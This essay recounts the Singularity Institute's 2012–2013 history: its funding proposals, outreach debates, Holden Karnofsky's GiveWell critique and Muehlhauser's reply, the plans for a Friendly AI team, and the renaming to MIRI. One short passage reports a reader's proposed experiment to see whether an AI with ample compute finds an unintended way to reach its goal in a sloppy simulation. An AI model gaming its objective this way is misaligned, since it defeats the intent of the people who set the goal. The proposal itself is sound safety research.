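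For each research grant, the institute would choose a paper it wanted written, find a suitable outside academic, and pay for an article in one of several named journals. The first grant went to the philosopher Rachael Briggs for an introduction to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices.

Some readers thought $20,000 was a lot for one article. Others replied that Briggs was so respected that one paper by her would attract more attention than dozens by other people, and that she would need months to condense about 200 pages of material into 20 or 30. The list of journals also raised concern, since no author can guarantee that a paper will pass peer review.

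One reader suggested offering a prize for the best paper instead, which might attract good researchers the institute had never heard of. When someone objected that the best people might not work without a guaranteed fee, the reader proposed spending $10,000 on a grant and $10,000 on a prize, then comparing the results. Few other suggestions in the discussion would have produced evidence about what the money achieved.

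### The danger of looking like cranks

Several of the proposals involved approaching people who hadn't asked to hear about AI risk. Muehlhauser wanted to send *Global Catastrophic Risks* to lists of bright students, and to print the opening chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction cheaply in Taiwan for leading mathematics and computer science departments. A reader warned that students might see this as spam and the institute as a group of cranks. Another disagreed, at least about the first book, because it came from Oxford University Press and had many authors, whose views no doubt differed. That is a fair answer for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, but it doesn't help much with the fan fiction. The same worry applied to the primers, because Muehlhauser had suggested leaving printed copies around university departments.

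The stakes were higher with professional AI researchers. In *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (2012), Muehlhauser named three people he thought worth reaching, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The institute was also studying scientists who had changed course because their work might be dangerous, such as Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project before the war ended. It hoped to learn what had persuaded them.

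One critic thought this was where the institute could do the most harm, because poor arguments would lead experts to associate AI safety with cranks. The critic's example was a LessWrong argument that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics must be right because it is the simplest, which the critic thought might impress novices but would put off experts. Other commenters disputed the physics at length, though one conceded much of the technical point.

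Another reader suggested that the institute start with the few AI researchers who already sympathised with it, let them correct its arguments, and ask them how to persuade the others. This would have cost very little and exposed the weak arguments before less forgiving people saw them.

People also disagreed about how to make the field academic. Muehlhauser counted only about four AI risk researchers at the institute, most of them part-time, and about four more at FHI. He suggested an annual conference and perhaps a journal in *Building the AI risk research community* (2012). A reader objected that a field gets its own journals and conferences because it has many researchers, and that having them too early could cut it off from related disciplines, but then noticed that a separate conference seemed to have worked for AGI. Someone else, commenting on the wiki proposal, had recommended starting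 with a session at an established conference on a subject that was already popular, such as the ethics of military robots, because the institute had no academic credibility to lend a new event.

### Ideas from readers

After the series ended, LessWrong user John Maxwell started a thread to collect more ideas, *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas* (2012). Maxwell asked people not to reread Muehlhauser's posts first, so that they wouldn't get stuck on the same ideas. He also asked them to divide the possibilities into broad categories, then into smaller ones, and to spend the most time on those that looked promising.

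One suggestion was to persuade funders of AI research that some of it was dangerous. Funders are far fewer than researchers and have less of a personal stake in any one project. Maxwell wanted the institute to publish guidelines on which kinds of AI research were safest, though he admitted that someone would first have to understand every major line of work in the field. A commenter believed that FHI was already planning something similar. Other readers proposed lobbying for official safety audits, or setting up a scholarship so that the institute could use the applications to find talented students. Someone asked how people would feel if a religious organisation did that.

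Another idea was to give an AI a simple task in a slightly sloppy simulated world, along with a great deal of computing power, and see whether it found an unintended way to reach its goal. If it did, the institute would have a real example to show sceptics in place of thought experiments. The institute would have learned something about the risk itself from either result, which was an advantage over most of Muehlhauser's own proposals.

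### What the institute carried out

The institute took Wei Dai's advice about the existing wiki. By November 2012 it had created or greatly expanded many articles there, and *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012) thanked eleven people for their work. The project's manager had put content ahead of presentation and hoped that LessWrong's users would fix the grammar and style. This work was meant to prepare for the more ambitious scholarly wiki. But the plans in MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012), an appeal published a month later, did not include that wiki, and the institute never built it. Years later, a reader who found the research still scattered commented on the original proposal to ask why nobody had built the wiki.

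The smaller projects did better. SPARC ran that summer as one of CFAR's first workshops. Sotala posted a draft of the survey paper to LessWrong on 16 November 2012. *Facing the Singularity*, Muehlhauser's own introduction to the subject and the model for the primers, became an ebook titled *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. Muehlhauser also announced a paper on timeless decision theory, which Alex Altair, rather than Briggs, had written as a research fellow at the institute.

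The institute also produced some strategic research. Muehlhauser had asked for money to study the economics of self-improving AI, and MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) gives "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" as an example of its work in this area. But in early 2013, after consulting more than twenty outside advisers, MIRI had decided to do less public outreach and to concentrate its research on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). It wasn't clear that more outreach would achieve much, and FHI was now doing more of it.

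This made "Open Problems in Friendly AI" more important than any of the other seven proposals, because mathematicians who wanted to help would need to know what the problems were. Muehlhauser had first suggested the document in April 2011, when he was an intern. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012), he planned for Yudkowsky to spend a month describing the problems on LessWrong and for about ten researchers to then turn the posts into an academic document. He still meant to keep some of the research agenda secret.

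By December 2012 Yudkowsky had published twelve posts of an introductory series, but not yet the one on the open problems. In October 2013, in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, he told Karnofsky that he needed to describe a number of open problems as quickly as possible, and that the first draft might go on Facebook.

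## Reorganising the institute

On 11 May 2012, two weeks before Muehlhauser began his series for donors, Karnofsky advised those donors in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* not to give to the institute. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. Karnofsky thought the institute should have some funding, but less than it was getting. He suggested that anyone determined to support the cause could use a donor-advised fund, which holds the money until the donor recommends grants, and give it later to an organisation working on the same risks.

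Part of Karnofsky's critique was technical. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome from a Friendly AI above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best minds had checked the design, because its makers would be relying entirely on a theory they couldn't test. He thought it would be safer to build an AI that worked as a tool, like Google Maps. Yudkowsky replied that the mathematics inside a powerful tool wouldn't be much easier to get right. The rest of the critique concerned the institute's competence, and Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, largely agreed with that part.

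### The objections and the reply

A reader reposted the organisational objections as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* so that people could discuss them separately. Muehlhauser answered them on 10 July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012).

Karnofsky had read a very large share of the institute's public writing without finding a clear answer to his technical objections. Muehlhauser accepted that the institute's arguments were often vague and listed *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* among the documents he had written to make them clearer. He also quoted Yudkowsky's point that every critic had a different "obvious" solution to Friendly AI, which is a fair excuse for not having answered Karnofsky in advance.

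Karnofsky also expected claims this important to have more impressive support. People had pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had watched both speak at the Summit and thought they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Muehlhauser conceded the point and said that, as far as he knew, the institute had never tried very hard to get endorsements.

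The institute's belief in its own rationality bothered Karnofsky more. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but thought they didn't show that Yudkowsky was rational, just as enjoyable essays about basketball don't show that their author can play. He wanted to see successful companies, major awards or clear innovations. Muehlhauser answered that rationality predicts success only weakly, and that inheriting a billion dollars would help more. But he admitted that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the institute's leaders had been "pretty irrational" about running it. This admission supports Karnofsky's main worry, that overconfident people would dismiss their critics and hire only those who already agreed with them.

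Most of the staff's time seemed to go to LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books, with little left for Friendly AI theory. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had to build a movement before it could fund or recruit a research team. He had told LessWrong's readers much the same thing that winter.

In 2009 two employees stole $118,803 from the institute, or 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Muehlhauser reported that the institute had won judgments ordering them to repay all of it, and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. At least three members of staff and the treasurer now checked the accounts. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, a reader said a friend studying accounting wanted to know why no outside accountant audited the books. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had to hire a bookkeeper first, and that seeking free help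 from an accounting firm was "somewhere around #27" on his list of urgent tasks. Yudkowsky recalled that the board had expected to lose donations by reporting the theft, but had reported it anyway, partly because embezzlers tend to steal from many charities before one prosecutes.

Muehlhauser named three projects from his series to show what donors could get from the institute but not from FHI: the scholarly wiki, the outreach to young mathematicians and "Open Problems in Friendly AI". He thought the institute's flexibility made it better suited to all three. This was weak evidence, because Karnofsky had asked what the institute had achieved and two of the three projects were still plans.

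Karnofsky replied that the broader the institute's mission was, the more impressive it had to be as a whole. If it only studied how to design a safe AI, donors could check its results against that aim. Muehlhauser had answered several of the criticisms by describing a wider mission, which included building a movement and hosting experts on the entire problem. This left donors with little to judge except the people. Muehlhauser was also asking which charity reduced AI risk best, while Karnofsky was comparing the institute with every charity that asks for money.

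Even a donor who cared only about AI risk could follow Karnofsky's advice and wait to donate. Muehlhauser's best answer was that the institute was already improving, and that reforming it would be easier than starting again because it had donors, supporters and experience with an odd subject.

### Reading the manual

Muehlhauser had never managed anything before. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that he had handled almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Much of what he introduced was standard material from beginners' guides to running a nonprofit.

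Yudkowsky thought the institute could not have made the improvements with the money it used to have. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that many of the changes had cost very little and that others had cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky then clarified that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either, and that donations had kept it going until it could hire Muehlhauser.

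The institute had not been looking for managers. One commenter had offered to help run it and was told to start another business instead. The same commenter recalled that the internal points system for visiting fellows rewarded LessWrong karma and conference papers, but not finding and fixing organisational problems.

Another reader suggested that if the staff had overlooked well-known methods for running a charity, they might also be overlooking basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Someone who had watched the Wikimedia Foundation grow replied that people at charities often take years to make these changes and always feel stupid afterwards. By that account the institute's delay was normal, though its staff were teaching other people to be unusually rational.

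### The 2011 plan, one year on

Karnofsky had welcomed the institute's strategic plan of August 2011 but found its goals either very basic, such as a new website, or very vague, such as more papers. On 16 July 2012, Muehlhauser reviewed all twenty goals in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012). By his descriptions, the institute had largely met about thirteen of them.

He was proudest of CFAR, which had its own website, had run well-reviewed retreats and had just gained charitable status. The institute had also taken on half a dozen research associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers, and it had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. It had cleaned up its donor database, arranged lines of credit so it could always make payroll, and got its staff to keep work logs. He estimated that volunteers were doing two to five times as much work per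 month as before.

The institute had done little to estimate the current level of AI risk. Muehlhauser wanted to hire someone to continue his strategic analysis but lacked the money. The institute had also done little to reach the wider public, and Yudkowsky's rationality books were on hold until a best-selling science writer could take them over. Plans for a Summit in Europe fell through for lack of money. Applying for outside grants would have to wait until Muehlhauser had fixed more of the organisation. He had never expected to solve problems in Friendly AI theory by the end of 2012.

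So Karnofsky's complaint about how the staff spent their time still applied. The institute had fully met only one of the plan's four research goals, which was to recruit researchers. Muehlhauser was also assessing his own work against a plan with no deadlines.

In that month's appeal, *SI’s Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012), the institute told donors that it had achieved most of the plan's near-term goals. Muehlhauser was more cautious in his review, writing that the institute was "a bit behind" his hopes because CFAR had taken so much effort. Money was also a worry, since one donor had failed to pay a promised $46,000 and the appeal had raised $70,000 of its $150,000 target. Supporters wanted research and weren't excited by office reform. Muehlhauser thought he could finish the reforms, but only if fundraising improved within three to six months.

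### Building toward a Friendly AI team

Muehlhauser had explained the purpose of this reorganising in June 2012, in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, which proposed preparing the institute to host a team that would design a Friendly AI. The preparation meant making the institute larger and better run, and finding or training people he called "superhero mathematicians". He did not think it obvious that the institute should ever have a Friendly AI team, but he argued that the preparation would be useful either way, because a more effective institute with very capable people could also pursue another strategy if one later looked better.

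He said which reforms had already happened and which were still ideas:

| Stage in June 2012 | Reforms |
|---|---|
| Done | Donor database, strategic plan, remote contractors, stronger central management, a shared office |
| Under way | Hiring a bookkeeper, improving the website, preparing slides for major donors, writing policies to make a tax audit less disruptive, spinning off CFAR, making the Summit more profitable and more useful for reducing AI risk |
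| Proposed | A board of trustees to raise money, an endowment for core researchers, advice from people who run advanced research institutes |

Staff were already planning the rationality organisation and booking speakers for the 2012 Summit when they wrote MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012).

The argument that preparation is useful either way is stronger for bookkeeping, which helps under any strategy, than for the team. One reader pointed out that if the institute became a competitor to other AGI projects, they could dismiss its warnings as self-serving. Keeping the work secret might also frighten off donors. The same reader imagined one backing away on learning that the institute was training high-school students for a secret AI project led by the author of a Harry Potter fan fiction. Preparing for a team could therefore damage the alternatives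 that Muehlhauser wanted to keep open.

Members of the team would need mathematical ability at about the level of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They would also have to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and so committed to reducing AI risk that no hedge fund could lure them away with dangerous knowledge in their heads. Muehlhauser thought the number of such people on Earth might be close to zero. Since mathematical talent seemed the hardest of these qualities to teach, he proposed to start with it:

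1. Find people with enough mathematical ability.
2. Train them in AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of those.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best.

Some people drop out at each step. One reader estimated that there are fewer than 500 olympiad medallists a year. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a fifth of them accept the training, a tenth of those become committed and a fifth of those get through the last two steps. That leaves 500 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 people a year. Muehlhauser replied that he had meant anyone at the medallists' level, with or without a medal. If there are ten times as many such people, the same rates leave 20 a year, but the institute would need another way to find them.

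### Would it find the right people?

Wei Dai noticed that the plan seemed to include one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, and a group of mathematicians. He asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes, and thought the institute shouldn't build the team at all if it couldn't recruit a second such thinker. Mathematicians can check whether a proof follows from its definitions, but a valid proof would still be useless if it relied on a badly chosen definition of safety. Another commenter suspected that the institute's staff treated mathematical and philosophical talent as nearly the same. Muehlhauser thanked Wei Dai and said he was writing a follow-up that would incorporate his points.

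Wei Dai also questioned the demand for altruism. He thought a highly rational person would be very uncertain about ethics and might not look especially altruistic, so the institute should prefer the more rational candidate if it had to choose. He even counted Yudkowsky's apparent certainty about utilitarianism as evidence against Yudkowsky's rationality. Another commenter replied that an uncertain person should still lean towards altruism, because one can often do a great deal for others while giving up little. This seems right for everyday generosity, but the institute would be choosing people who might one day control a superhuman AI. A further commenter doubted that good behaviour in ordinary life is much evidence of how someone would act with that kind of power, and a three-month trial could not test this either.

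The longest argument was about olympiads. Readers objected that contest problems are artificial, that many talented people never enter, and that coaching and well-off parents help. A former chemistry medallist reported that two teammates were now studying medicine "to make money". Muehlhauser asked for better predictors of raw mathematical ability than olympiads, the Putnam competition for undergraduates or a perfect score on the mathematics SAT at an early age. Someone suggested original research, but the reply was that few teenagers have the chance to do any, and that a supervisor has often chosen the problem and guided those who do.

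Paul Christiano, an olympiad silver medallist and a research associate at the institute, gave the most careful defence. He said that contests miss most people of comparable ability, but produce fewer false positives than almost any other sign of ability available before a research career begins. That makes them a reasonable way to choose students for a summer school. They are less useful for staffing a research team soon, since a teenager would need another five to ten years of study before doing basic research.

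Some readers wanted to widen the search. A young mathematician pointed out that a new theory needs a few highly original people and many others to develop their ideas, so the institute could save money by accepting more ordinary mathematicians who met the other criteria. Another reader suggested giving outsiders safe problems that resembled the dangerous ones, then inviting whoever did best to work on the rest. This was a better test than a medal because the institute would see people do the actual work, and would keep any results even if those people never joined.

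### Mathematicians or strategists?

Later in 2012, Wei Dai asked why the institute had produced so few good strategists and suggested that it recruit "hero strategists" ahead of "hero mathematicians". Muehlhauser agreed that strategy was important but said strategists were harder to assess. A mathematician could soon show some value by commenting on a formal problem or by spreading the institute's ideas among colleagues. A would-be strategist had to read about 500 pages and spend months talking to staff before anyone could judge their value. Muehlhauser expected that advertising for strategists would attract many people who had thought about the subject for a month and read less than 100 pages. He hoped instead that some of the mathematicians would turn out to be good at strategy, as he thought Wei Dai and Christiano had.

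Hiring mathematicians first would save effort in assessing candidates, which mattered for an institute with so few staff. But that was a reason to hire them first only if mathematics was also holding the institute back, and Muehlhauser himself had said that strategy was bogged down. Strategists were hard to assess largely because so many of the institute's arguments were still unwritten. Wei Dai later argued that newcomers didn't need to know the unpublished arguments and could make progress by building on the public ones. Another reader suggested sending newcomers to LessWrong to see how they did, which would take even less effort.

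### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Over the following months the institute gave up its other activities. CFAR took over rationality training. In December 2012 the institute sold the Singularity Summit, along with the Singularity name, to Singularity University, a teaching organisation in Silicon Valley. That June, Muehlhauser had still been counting on the Summit for income other than donations. A reader of *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* had asked why the institute planned to part with rationality training but keep the conference. The institute became MIRI early in 2013.

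Muehlhauser explained MIRI's turn to mathematics in the October 2013 conversation with Karnofsky that Open Philanthropy published. He said that nobody else seemed likely to make technical progress on Friendly AI, that mathematics attracted stronger thinkers than strategy did, and that academics took it more seriously. He also expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to design a safe system, such as how many possible AIs are close to a Friendly one in design but worse than one that simply kills everybody. Other organisations, including CFAR, FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, were now doing the strategic research, rationality training and community-building that had once kept the institute busy.

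Inside MIRI, Muehlhauser and Helm ran the administration and organised research workshops, with help from a colleague. Christiano was developing a result in mathematical logic from a November 2012 workshop. He had just presented it at Harvard and was preparing a journal article. Muehlhauser was also starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and inviting people from the workshops, in the hope that mathematicians would become strategists.

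Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who took part in the conversation, wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. He also doubted that an AI's builders had to design in safety from the start. Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that Google had trained statistically, even if no one understood exactly how it worked. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with that, provided the learning algorithm was well understood. He was much more nervous about learned components that could decide how the AI rewrote itself. He no longer insisted that MIRI build the Friendly AI, but he thought whoever did would need to care about safety far more than any existing AI project did.

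When Wei Dai asked what the workshops had taught MIRI about strategy, Muehlhauser answered, "Very little so far". He said it was still early, and that he still hoped to find out how hard Friendly AI was, which researchers it needed and how much of the work outsiders could do. Wei Dai thought the workshops were an expensive way to learn this. He also still worried about open research, because MIRI would be unable to stop the people it had attracted if it later decided the work was dangerous.

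Nate Soares became executive director in 2015 and, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, kept MIRI on the course that Muehlhauser had set. Muehlhauser went to work at GiveWell, on the project that became Open Philanthropy, and later led its grantmaking on AI governance. MIRI has since turned towards policy. One reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* asked whether MIRI should work on cooperation to halt AI progress or on enhancing human minds, for example by uploading them.
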